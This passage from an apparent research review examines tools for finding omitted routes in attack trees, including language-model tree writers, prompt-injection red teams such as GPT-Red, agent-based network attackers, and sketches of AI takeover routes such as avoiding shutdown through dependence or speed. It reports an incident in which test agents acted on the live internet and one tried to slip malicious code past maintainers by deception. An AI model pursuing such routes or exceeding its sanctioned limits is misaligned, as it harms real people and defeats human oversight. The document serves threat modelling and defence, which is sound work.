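| The paths included some of them | 2 |
| The paths included none of them | 24 |

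A check that tested only whether the goal was reachable would have passed all 54 graphs, including the 24 that missed the solution entirely. Only four of the puzzles needed more than one kind of flaw, and the paths included every kind needed for just one of those four.

On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph used none of the relevant kinds of flaw. Stevanovic and Wachter call these paths noise, but add that some might be real attacks the puzzle's author didn't intend. The difference matters a great deal to an analyst looking for omitted routes, but the experiment can't settle it because nobody tried to carry out the paths. It also can't show whether the misses came from the scanners, the translation of their findings into facts, or the rules.

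MulVAL's own reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds, out of 24.9 for the whole process. The search is fast, and most of the difficulty lies in giving it the right facts and rules.

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) also extend MulVAL in *ATAG*, but they wrote their rules themselves. They analyse applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. A typical rule is that an agent can be manipulated if it has a certain weakness and receives its input from an agent that an attacker has already manipulated. With such rules, MulVAL traced how a malicious instruction could pass through a three-agent trip planner until the last agent recommended a dangerous place.

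According to Gandhi and colleagues, ATAG captured all the attacks they had demonstrated. This result was almost certain, because they had written a set of rules for each attack scenario. ATAG's more useful contribution is a vocabulary for describing how problems spread between AI agents, which a takeover library would also need. They had little written material to draw on, and their database of language-model weaknesses held only 44 records, taken from three papers and their own attacks.

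### Models that write the whole tree

Regulations require carmakers to analyse threats to their vehicles, and analysts usually draw the attack trees for this by hand. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues present DefenseWeaver, which writes the trees with a language model. The user provides a diagram of the car's components and their connections, with details such as software versions. They also choose the attacker's goal, the component where the attack must end, and the places where it may begin.

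DefenseWeaver first uses an ordinary search algorithm to list every path through the diagram from a starting point to the end point that doesn't visit a component twice. It then cuts these paths into small pieces, each with one component and one thing the attacker wants to achieve there. A language model writes a small tree of AND and OR nodes for each piece. Yang and colleagues had trained this model further on more than 1,000 small trees written by experts. In a second role, a language model joins the small trees together, sends back any that don't fit their neighbours to be rewritten, and deletes steps that the user has ruled out. In a third role, a language model rates how feasible each step is.

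The search algorithm fixes the order of the components, so the language model can't skip one, which makes disconnected steps less likely. But some of these design choices can remove real routes. For instance, a user may rule out social engineering, which would delete every route in a takeover tree that depends on manipulating people. Ignoring repeat visits could also remove routes, since an AI system might gain influence over the same institution twice by different means.

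The ratings also understate the difficulty of long routes. Schneier added up the costs of the steps under an AND node, but DefenseWeaver uses only the rating of the hardest step. A route with ten moderately difficult steps therefore gets the same feasibility rating as a route with one.

Yang and colleagues used DefenseWeaver on components from four real cars. Security testers tried paths it had rated at least moderately feasible and confirmed 11 of them, which the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. This is strong evidence that a tree written by a language model can contain real routes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of paths that the testers tried without success.

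DefenseWeaver produced different attacks for two of the components that did the same job in different cars, even though the attacker would pass through the same sequence of components in both. The attacks differed because the cars ran different software and only one had a debugging port. In a third car, the attack used a feature that the manufacturer had added to stop an older type of attack.

Yang and colleagues also tried DefenseWeaver on a drone and a ship's navigation system, but they only compared its output with earlier studies and did no live testing. They report in one passage that DefenseWeaver reproduced the known attacks and found no others, but in another they list one additional attack for each system. Even if the second passage is right, both additional attacks appear in other publications they cite.

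### Good beginnings and endings, weak middles

In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an attack a language model can supply. They chose four well-documented attacks, on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3, and experts broke each attack down into steps. The GARAGE software gives a language model a description of the car's computers and networks, along with relevant extracts from a collection of 12,786 CVEs and 140 incident reports.

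For each test, Pi and colleagues removed the attack being tested from the collection and left the car's make and model out of the prompt. Eight language models attempted each of the four cars ten times, making 320 runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the eight, marked the results. Two other language models marked half of the runs and ranked the results similarly.

The table shows how often the language models supplied a valid or partly valid step at six stages of the attacks.

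| Stage | Valid or partly valid |
|---|---|
| Getting into the car's systems | 95% |
| Gaining more privileges | 82.5% |
| Keeping access | 60% |
| Controlling the compromised system remotely | 32.5% |
| Running the attacker's code | 15% |
| Affecting how the car works | 98.8% |

Pi and colleagues explain that attacks on different cars start and end in similar ways, because cars have similar points of entry and similar internal networks controlling their functions. But the middle of an attack often depends on software that only one manufacturer uses. In 80 runs on the Jeep, no language model produced a fully valid step for keeping access, because that step depended on details of the car's file system. Pi and colleagues conclude that language models can generate the general pattern of an attack, but human experts have to supply the details for a particular target.

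The language models also struggled to put steps in a workable order. Pi and colleagues gave each graph two scores out of 100. The lenient score credited each correct step on its own, while the strict score gave no credit for anything after the first broken step. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 on the strict score, and the five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, averaged 39.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, scored 48.0 on the lenient score and 34.9 on the strict one, so it often identified correct steps but could not connect them into an attack. GPT-5.2 had the best score on the BMW, 83.9, but scored only 40.6 on the Jeep, where it usually assumed a common entry point that was wrong for that car and so lost credit for every later step.

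In 76.9% of the graphs, the model included at least one element that did not exist or had no basis in the description of the car, such as a made-up CVE number or protocol. The rate ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder. A person has to check these graphs before using them.

The test may also overstate how well language models cope with an unfamiliar attack. When Pi and colleagues removed all the CVEs and reports, the average strict mark was 47.8, compared with 46.6 with them. The difference is too small to be meaningful, which suggests that the models relied on knowledge from their training. That training may have included the four attacks, and a model could recognise a car from its architecture without seeing its name. The models did more than recite, though, since the Jeep attack is probably the most famous of the four and had the lowest average score. Pi and colleagues add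 that the models always had at least three other documented car attacks to learn from. A new attack might have no such precedents.

The gap in the middle is discouraging for takeover trees, because "avoid shutdown" is already one of their vaguest parts. If the pattern from cars carries over, a language model would write plausible openings and endings but be least useful in the middle, where analysts most need help. The results could well be worse for takeover, which has no documented cases.

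### Which omissions each approach can repair

| What the tree omits | Language model writes actions, software searches them | Language model writes the tree |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of known steps | The search can cover every combination in the formal model | The tree has only the combinations that the language model writes |
| An unlisted step | The language model can add it, but it must match the library's vocabulary | The language model can add it in ordinary words |
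| A kind of system or actor | The language model can add it only if the prompt leaves room for it | The language model can add it only if the prompt leaves room for it |

DefenseWeaver falls between the columns. Its search algorithm covers every path between components that doesn't visit the same component twice, but within each component it has only the steps that the language model wrote.

None of these systems did much to find overlooked actors, because people chose which actors to consider before the language model started. CVE2AP's prompt describes the attacker, and DefenseWeaver's user picks the goal and the points of entry. If an analyst asked either system only about seizure, it would add detail to that branch and never add one for handover.

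Yang and colleagues suggest automating the choice of goals as well. They would train a language model on experts' past scenarios, sorted into six standard categories of threat. This would save work, but it would probably teach the model to repeat the experts' choices. Asking the model an open question, such as "who else could end up in control?", seems more promising for finding omitted routes to takeover, though the model would also make more things up.

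### Comparisons with human experts

For their comparison, Yang and colleagues recruited seven security professionals with three to 12 years' experience. Each drew trees for the four car components, the drone and the ship's navigation system. At least four weeks later, they scored the trees from 1 to 4 on five qualities, without knowing that a language model had written some of them. Yang and colleagues lightly reworded the model's trees to disguise them, and nobody scored their own work.

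| Average | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Time per tree | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

The gap was largest for novelty, where the experts scored near the bottom of the scale. They tended to overlook attacks outside their own experience. Some included components that the system didn't have, and some treated the two similar car components as one and so missed the debugging port.

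These scores are a good argument for asking a language model for a second opinion, but weaker evidence that it finds what experts omit. A reviewer can find a step novel even if it would never work, and nobody tested the trees for the drone or the ship. The table also compares DefenseWeaver with the average expert, whereas an analyst would want to know what it adds to the work of all seven experts combined. Yang and colleagues mention that the seventh expert's trees added nothing to those of the first six. The group had apparently run out of ideas, so any working route that only DefenseWeaver listed would have been a real omission, but an average novelty score doesn't show how many such routes there were.

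Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They used six tools to produce 56 threat models (lists of possible threats to a system) for two applications that involve biometric authentication. They compared these lists with four baselines that represent the work of novice and expert human threat modellers, using software that matched threats by comparing the meanings of sentences.

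The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. The wording and structure of the prompts affected the results about as much as the language model's reasoning ability, so better prompts or newer models might have helped.

The two studies tested different tools on different systems, so neither refutes the other. Mollaeefar and colleagues would give a tool no credit for a threat that no person had listed, while DefenseWeaver's reviewers could give the same threat a high novelty score. Neither method shows that the threat is real, so the 11 paths that testers confirmed are more convincing, even though there are so few.

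### Why agreement with experts is a poor score

Suppose a system has 14 real attack routes and the experts have listed ten of them. Three language models also list ten routes each. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| | Routes that the experts listed | Real routes that the experts missed | False routes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
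| Model C | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |

Model A has a perfect score, but an analyst who already has the experts' list would learn nothing from its output. Model B found every route the experts missed, and it has the same score as Model C, which missed all of them and listed four invented routes.

Let M be the set of routes that a language model lists, E the experts' list and R the set of real routes. The two quantities are:

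agreement = |M ∩ E| / |M|

omitted routes found = |(M ∩ R) \ E|

The first formula doesn't contain R, so agreement doesn't depend on whether the additional routes are real. Low agreement isn't a reliable sign of originality either, because invented routes lower it as much as discovered ones do.

Training a language model on experts' trees gives it examples of correct steps and sensible structure, but may also draw its output towards E. DefenseWeaver's novelty score shows that a model can keep some originality after such training.

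### Scoring against known flaws

*ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes a language-model tool for analysing threats to applications that contain language models, and notes that there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model. A later study, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), replaces the experts' list with a list of known flaws. It compares ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on AzureGoat and Vulnerable Bank, two deliberately insecure applications. Each threat model's score depends on how many of the application's flaws it covers.

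Suppose the list of known flaws in the made-up example contains all 14 real routes. Models A and B would each score 10 out of 14, and Model C would score 6. The score now separates Model B from Model C, but not from Model A. To measure what a tool adds to the experts' work, an evaluator needs both lists and should count only the real flaws that the experts missed. Model B would then score 4 out of 4, and Model A would score 0.

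Checking a tool's output against a list of known flaws also has problems. The list may be incomplete, so a threat that isn't on it could be made up or could be a real flaw that nobody had listed. The same uncertainty applies to the noise in Stevanovic and Wachter's graphs. If a language model's training data includes descriptions of the applications, the tool may be remembering the flaws rather than finding them. An evaluator also has to decide how specific a threat must be to count. "An attacker alters data" would cover many flaws without helping anyone fix them, and the broad leaves of the takeover tree have the same problem.

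Analysts cannot test a takeover tree by building a deliberately vulnerable world economy. They could instead hide one branch of a published tree and see whether a language model restores it, much as Pi and colleagues hid one car attack at a time. But the published trees contain only routes somebody has already imagined, and a language model may have learned the hidden branch from its training data.

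### Takeover trees

None of these researchers applied their software to AI takeover or had a language model write or extend a takeover tree. ATAG comes closest in subject matter because it models systems of AI agents, but in its models an outsider attacks those agents.

The most natural first use of the CVE2AP approach would be on existing scenarios, such as the 40 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected. A language model could translate their steps into actions with a shared vocabulary, and a planner could then look for routes that combine steps from different authors, which could reveal combinations that no single author had considered. The language model would need to write accurate preconditions for steps that the scenarios describe only loosely, and there is no expert-written reference version to check these against, unlike for the 21 CVEs.

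DefenseWeaver would be harder to adapt because Yang and colleagues limit it to systems that a user can represent as components with clear connections. For takeover, an analyst could draw a rough diagram of AI developers, cloud companies, governments and infrastructure operators, with lines to show who can pay or instruct whom. The software would then find every path between these institutions that doesn't visit any of them twice, and the language model would suggest how influence might pass along each connection. The tree would omit any institution that the analyst left out of the diagram.

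Baum's caution about publishing the requirements for takeover would also apply to software that turns a vague leaf in a tree into specific steps. Researchers who used such software to produce a useful takeover tree might therefore keep most of the tree private.

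## AI agents run as attackers in test environments

An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, by software that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. Unlike a planner or a language model that works from a description, an agent can find out whether a step succeeds by trying it on the system itself or on a test copy.

### The agent loop

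A tester gives the agent a goal, some tools and an environment to act in. The agent chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result joins the record that the model reads before it chooses again. If g is the goal, aₜ the action at step t and oₜ its result, the next action depends on everything so far:

aₜ₊₁ = π(g, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

Here π stands for the model together with its instructions and software. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

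The record of a successful run includes dead ends and detours as well as the route that worked. Analysts group the actions into steps, note what each step required and changed, and drop the steps the agent didn't need. If they aren't sure whether a step was needed, they can repeat the run without it. They can then add the resulting minimal route to an attack tree.

An agent can find steps that nobody had listed. Suppose an agent plays the AI system in a simulated company, and its goal is to gain computing power. The takeover library has two steps for this, buying and seizing. The agent learns that one department lends out idle machines, and asks to borrow them. Analysts can then add "borrow resources" to the library and have the planner search for longer routes that use it. However, the agent could find this step only because the designers had included the lending department in the simulation,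 even though they had overlooked this use of it.

Failed agent runs can't prove that a model contains no route, as an exhaustive planner can, because an agent may miss a route that exists. If an agent finds a particular route with probability p in each independent run, it finds the route at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p = 5%, ten runs will all miss the route about 60% of the time.

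Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if the AI system they constrain tried to defeat them. An AI red team plays the part of that system, so the results apply to the real system only if the red team is a good enough substitute for it.

### GPT-Red and the effect of more compute

An agent's chance of success depends partly on how much computing power it gets in training and during the attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other AI models. It specialises in prompt injection, the planting of text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's.

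OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn by playing against each other. In each round, the training software picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may write. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. An attack earns no reward if automatic checks find that it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. As each side improves, the other has to improve to keep earning rewards.

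In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues measured how the number of attempts affected success, using a model they had not trained as an attacker. They compared independent attempts with the same number made in sequence, where the model could learn from each failure. Success rose with the number of attempts in both cases, but the sequential attacker did better, and its lead grew as attempts were added. The formula for independent runs therefore underestimates the chance of success for an agent that remembers its failures.

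Training also helped. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it was built from, made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red continued to make progress. In scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean it is better than people in general, who may think of kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

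In early experiments, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. An analyst searching for omitted routes who tunes a red team to one target could therefore end up with hundreds of successes that are all variations on one route.

GPT-Red is also limited because its users choose its goal and where it can write. In attack-tree terms, it searches one leaf very thoroughly but can't add a branch with a different goal or actor.

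OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attempts in the contest scenarios. Wallace and colleagues had kept some scenarios and kinds of attack out of the training. On these, GPT-5.6's average resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although scoring errors made a perfect result impossible on some tests. The training clearly helped against attacks that GPT-5.6 had not seen, but the protection was incomplete, so a trained model can still be vulnerable to attacks that its red team omitted.

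### How far AEGIS carries out its routes

*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chains attacks across a whole network, whereas GPT-Red attacks one point at a time. The team works at a Singapore Armed Forces cyber test centre that runs exercises where defenders practise against a planned attack. Experts spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths for one exercise in 2025.

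Tung and colleagues first tried two existing agents on the 46-machine exercise network. Neither agent had any inside knowledge. Both mapped the network, but one never broke in. The other broke in on all three of its runs but never got beyond the first machine. The agents tended to dismiss approaches without testing them and to focus on one part of the network too early.

AEGIS starts with administrator access, which lets it list the software on every machine. It searches public sources for exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw) and tries each one separately against its target. AEGIS then checks on the target machine whether the exploit worked, rather than relying on the agent's report.

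AEGIS next looks for a chain of these exploits, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point, the search has to choose between steps that look promising and steps that it has hardly tried. The standard rule for this choice gives each step the score

q + c√(ln N / n)

where q is the step's estimated value, N is the number of times the search has reached this point, n is the number of times it has chosen this step from here, and c sets how much weight to give to exploration. AEGIS bases the first estimates on how confident it was in each exploit after testing it alone. If an exploit fails, its value drops to zero at that point in the search, but AEGIS may try it again from elsewhere in the network.

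Planners normally run this kind of search on a model of the network, but AEGIS carries out every step on the real exercise network. Each step takes 10 to 20 minutes, so a single agent could try at most 144 in a day, whereas the planner in Bob's office found most of its complete plans in under a second. But any path that AEGIS completes has worked at least once, from the first break-in to the final objective. A human operator still had to play the victim when a step needed one, and AEGIS needed some human guidance to produce attacks that would avoid detection.

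The exercise used three AEGIS paths, combined into two scenarios. The 75 participants whose answers Tung and colleagues analysed found these scenarios as instructive, engaging, believable and challenging as the human-written ones. This is a good result for training, but it doesn't show that AEGIS covers the same routes. Its two scenarios reached three and four machines, while the human-written ones reached 11 and 28. The human-written scenarios also included methods for spreading to many machines at once and keeping access for later, which AEGIS can't generate. AEGIS relies mainly on published exploits, so it mostly adds proof that a combination of known steps works.

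Before the exercise, AEGIS revealed open ports, default passwords and lax firewall rules that the network's designers hadn't intended.

### Designed and undesigned routes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a practice network called The Last Ones. Its designers built in a 32-step attack that ends with full control of the simulated company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, which testers use to score an agent's progress. The agent is fairly simple, with standard security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

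AISI updated the results in May 2026, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Reported | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First evaluation | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | First evaluation | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

In the first evaluation, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models that finished. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time.

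An agent that completes the 32 steps has worked out a long route that nobody showed it. But the designers already knew the route, so the result adds nothing to their attack tree. It is more useful as a test of the agent's ability to find routes, since a red team that can't find a known route is unlikely to find many unknown ones. The network is also easier to attack than most real targets, because AISI gives the agent its initial access, no defenders respond, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

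Some tests specify less of the attack route in advance. In one, Claude Mythos worked out its own way to gain higher privileges instead of following a script, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

AISI's clearest example of agents finding a route that nobody planted comes from a test copy of its own research platform. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff gave several models an ordinary researcher's access and had them try to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see. The agents found a five-step chain that let one user get into other users' work. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

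AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The route was a missing branch because it was real and the defenders had no record of it. AISI has since fixed the problem.

The project also compared agents that could act on the platform with models that only read its source code. The agents gave more conclusive results. The models that only read the code produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but many of these problems were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already dealt with some of the rest. Reading the code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort through the results.

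### Flaws that people had missed for years

A single network is a small sample, but software projects provide a larger one. Many have been open to inspection for decades, and their maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. Most of these flaws are single steps in a route rather than whole routes.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had identified in a single release of its Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two of the published examples were 15 and 20 years old. Some were in code that people had tested extensively by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to make it crash. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, including those 271, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

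Mozilla had tried language models before, but older ones such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system runs the agent loop, in which it forms a guess about a bug, writes a test, runs it and discards the guess if it can't reproduce the problem. Reproducing a bug doesn't prove that an attacker could use it. Mozilla generally rates severity from the way the program fails, without building a working attack. It says that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

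Mozilla's logs also recorded many attempts by the agents at one type of attack that an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked. Defenders rarely get such direct evidence that a safeguard is working, and an attack tree that recorded only successes would omit it.

AI tools have found long-standing flaws in other projects too. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that an AI tool found a flaw in NGINX, a widely used web server, that had been there since 2015. NGINX's owner, F5, rated its severity 9.2 out of 10. The article also says that one Microsoft researcher and an intern spent three months using AI to examine parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They sent its maintainers 59 bug reports, which led to 33 CVE entries. The bugs were more than eight years old on average, and three were over 20.

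Some omissions were combinations of known parts. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used its AI model Claude to review 25 open source projects. Claude found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted even though the documentation didn't explain how they would behave together. In one project, two settings had conflicted for 21 years, with one switching off a security check that the other was supposed to turn on. Anthropic also reported unnecessarily exposed code to the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for remote access, who released a fix.

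The share of AI reports that turn out to be wrong depends heavily on who checks them and when.

| Findings | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,752 that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical | Mostly outside security firms | 90.6% valid; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| Five that Mythos Preview had called confirmed vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program | The maintainers | One vulnerability, one ordinary bug, three false positives |
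| Just over 400 reports to OpenSSL, an encryption library, from people and AI tools | The maintainers | 43 published CVEs |

The first row comes from Anthropic's initial update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, and implies a false-positive rate of 9.4%. The reviewers had assessed only 28% of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. If they began with the most convincing ones, the rate for all such findings could be higher.

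VulnCheck, a security company, doubts a later Anthropic figure of 91.4%. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in 113 software projects, and even more that were duplicates or withdrawn. It also describes the curl result. The doubt is reasonable, but a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so counting it as a false positive would understate the model's accuracy.

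The OpenSSL figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. About one report in ten led to a published CVE. Some of the others described real problems that were already known or had little effect on security.

Filtering findings before anyone contacts the maintainers also changes the false-positive rate. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The rate for the raw findings would differ greatly from the rate for those 99 reports.

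These figures are all about software, so analysts couldn't assume that nine in ten steps an AI red team proposed for a takeover tree were valid.

### What a strong red team costs

Training is the largest expense for a specialised attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it had used to train its recent GPT-5 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Few organisations could afford that, but many could pay for a general model and more attempts.

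The cost of those attempts varies widely. Ten runs on the 32-step network at the full budget would use a billion tokens, and AISI expects performance to keep improving with more tokens. By contrast, all of AISI's work on its own platform used less than £1,000 in tokens.

People's time may be the tighter limit. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. OpenSSL went from about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 to as many as 70. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a false report can take longer to deal with than a real one, because it is often harder to show that nobody could exploit the reported bug. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports, and that Google suspended its reward programme for open-source software from 1 October 2026 after a surge in invalid submissions.

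A strong AI red team is also a security risk, because anyone who obtains it could use it to carry out attacks. Tung and colleagues withheld AEGIS's source code because they thought people could turn parts of it into ready-made attack tools.

### Tests that reached real people

An agent that looks for unlisted steps may find some outside the test environment. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see everything the models could do.

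AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten of those runs, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm. The agent had been trying to complete its assigned task, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

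Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. These numbers don't reliably show how often each model would behave this way, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used.

AISI writes that "AI agents explore routes their operators did not intend", which is what an analyst looking for omitted routes wants them to do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions encouraged this behaviour by leading the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. But agents also went outside those limits when the instructions were correct.

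AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, stopped related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in 2026, and laboratories halted some of their evaluations. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that runs such tests, traces its own problems to one of its most sophisticated sets of simulated attacks. Its evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours from start to finish, which can't leave much time to check that a complicated simulation is sealed.

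AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It will also require a specific justification for internet access. Its report doesn't give a date for resuming the evaluations it stopped.

Takeover routes are harder to test under restrictions like these, because many of them depend on persuading people or doing business with them. Testers can't let an agent practise on the public. They could have other language models play officials and customers in a closed simulation, but persuading a language model doesn't show that the agent could persuade a person.

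## Checking, merging and counting the proposed routes

Before adding a search's proposed route to a tree, an analyst has to check that every step has what it requires, that the steps reach the goal, that the tree doesn't already contain the route, and that somebody could really carry it out.

Suppose a language model proposes the following route to takeover. An AI system offers a useful service for free. People give up the alternatives until they depend on the system too much to switch it off. The system uses this dependence to obtain resources, and then defeats its opponents.

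The proposal fails the first check because "Become indispensable" requires resources in the four-step takeover library, and this system has none yet. But the library may be wrong. A system running on its developer's computers could perhaps become indispensable before it had any resources of its own. If so, the precondition is too strict and has kept the planner from finding this route. An analyst who discarded every proposal that failed the check would miss such errors in the library.

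If the analyst drops the precondition and adds a step that turns dependence into resources, the route reaches the goal. The analyst will find it harder to judge whether the route is new, because its middle resembles the handover branch and its ending resembles seizure, and harder still to judge whether it would work.

### Four properties of a branch

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) gives a formal test of whether a node's children match its goal. In the paper's example, an intruder wants to reach a safe without a camera detecting him. He can climb through a window if it is open, or find two keys, unlock two doors and switch off the camera on the way.

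Short node names such as "enter the room" leave out where the attacker starts. Audinot and colleagues therefore label each node with a pair of conditions ⟨ι, γ⟩. A path is a sequence of system states, and it achieves the node's goal if ι holds in its first state and γ holds in its last. For a given node, let P be the set of paths that achieve its goal, and let C be the set of paths that achieve its children's goals, combined by AND or OR.

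| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | C ∩ P ≠ ∅ | At least one path through the children achieves the goal |
| Under-Match | C ⊆ P | Every path through the children achieves the goal |
| Over-Match | C ⊇ P | Every path that achieves the goal goes through the children |
| Match | C = P | The children cover the goal exactly |

Audinot and colleagues then add a roof window to the building and specify in both branches of the tree that it is closed. Every route in the tree still works, so Under-Match holds. But an intruder could enter through the window, which neither branch covers, so Over-Match fails.

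Under-Match is enough for someone who wants to find a weakness, but a defender planning countermeasures needs Over-Match. Experts usually work from example scenarios, and according to Audinot and colleagues this gives them trees with only the Meet property. A tree can have this property, the weakest form of correctness, and still omit most of the routes.

In the takeover example, suppose an analyst draws an OR node labelled "Avoid shutdown", whose end condition is that people can't switch the system off. Its two children are persuading the people in charge to leave the system running and making a shutdown too damaging to carry out. Meet holds because of the second child. Under-Match fails because people who agreed to leave the system running can change their minds. The analyst could repair the node by narrowing the first child to persuading people to give up the means of shutting the system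 down.

For OR nodes, and for AND nodes whose steps have a fixed order, a program can check all four properties in time that grows polynomially with the size of the system model. For AND nodes whose steps can overlap, some of the checks are NP-complete or co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even the polynomial-time checks can be slow, because the size of the model includes its states, which can be as numerous as those of a full attack graph.

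*On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (Nishihara, Souma and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check attack trees without a full model of the system's behaviour. Each attack is given an effect, a change it directly causes, and a branch is consistent if the children's combined effects imply the parent's. The effects may first need translating to the same level of detail. For example, "the password is disclosed" describes a component, and the corresponding effect on the whole login function is "an intruder can get past it". This method suits takeover better, since an analyst can compare "people agree to leave it running" with "people can't switch it off" without listing every state of the world.

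### The definition of a missing attack

The roof window is what Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues (2023), in *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling*, call a missing attack. Their definition applies to a correctly labelled tree, in which every attack under a node achieves the goal in that node's label. If t is such a tree, g is the label at its root and routes(t) is the set of attacks it contains, then

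missing attacks = attacks(g) \ routes(t)

where attacks(g) is the set of all attacks that achieve g. In their example, an attacker needs a credential to log in to a server, and can eavesdrop on a user, guess the password by brute force or use an exploit to create a new one. If a tree has a node labelled "get a credential" but only the first two methods below it, the exploit is missing.

The repaired "Avoid shutdown" node has a missing attack too, because neither child covers a system that avoids shutdown by acting faster than people can respond.

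The analyst can use the definition to place a proposed route in the tree. The analyst starts at the root and keeps moving down to any child whose label covers the route. If no child's label covers it, the new branch belongs under the current node. If the analyst reaches a leaf, the tree already contains the route, at least at that level of detail.

An analyst could also hide a missing attack by narrowing the label above it. If "Avoid shutdown" became "Avoid shutdown through persuasion or dependence", the attacks below would cover the whole label. Gadyatskaya and colleagues prefer the narrowest correct labels because these describe a tree's contents most precisely. But the omission would remain one level up, where the parent's label still covers acting quickly, so analysts looking for gaps should keep the root label broad.

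In computer security, a program can derive attacks(g) from a model of the system. Nobody has such a model for takeover, so people can use the definition to classify a missing route that somebody has proposed, but not to generate one.

### Grades of validation

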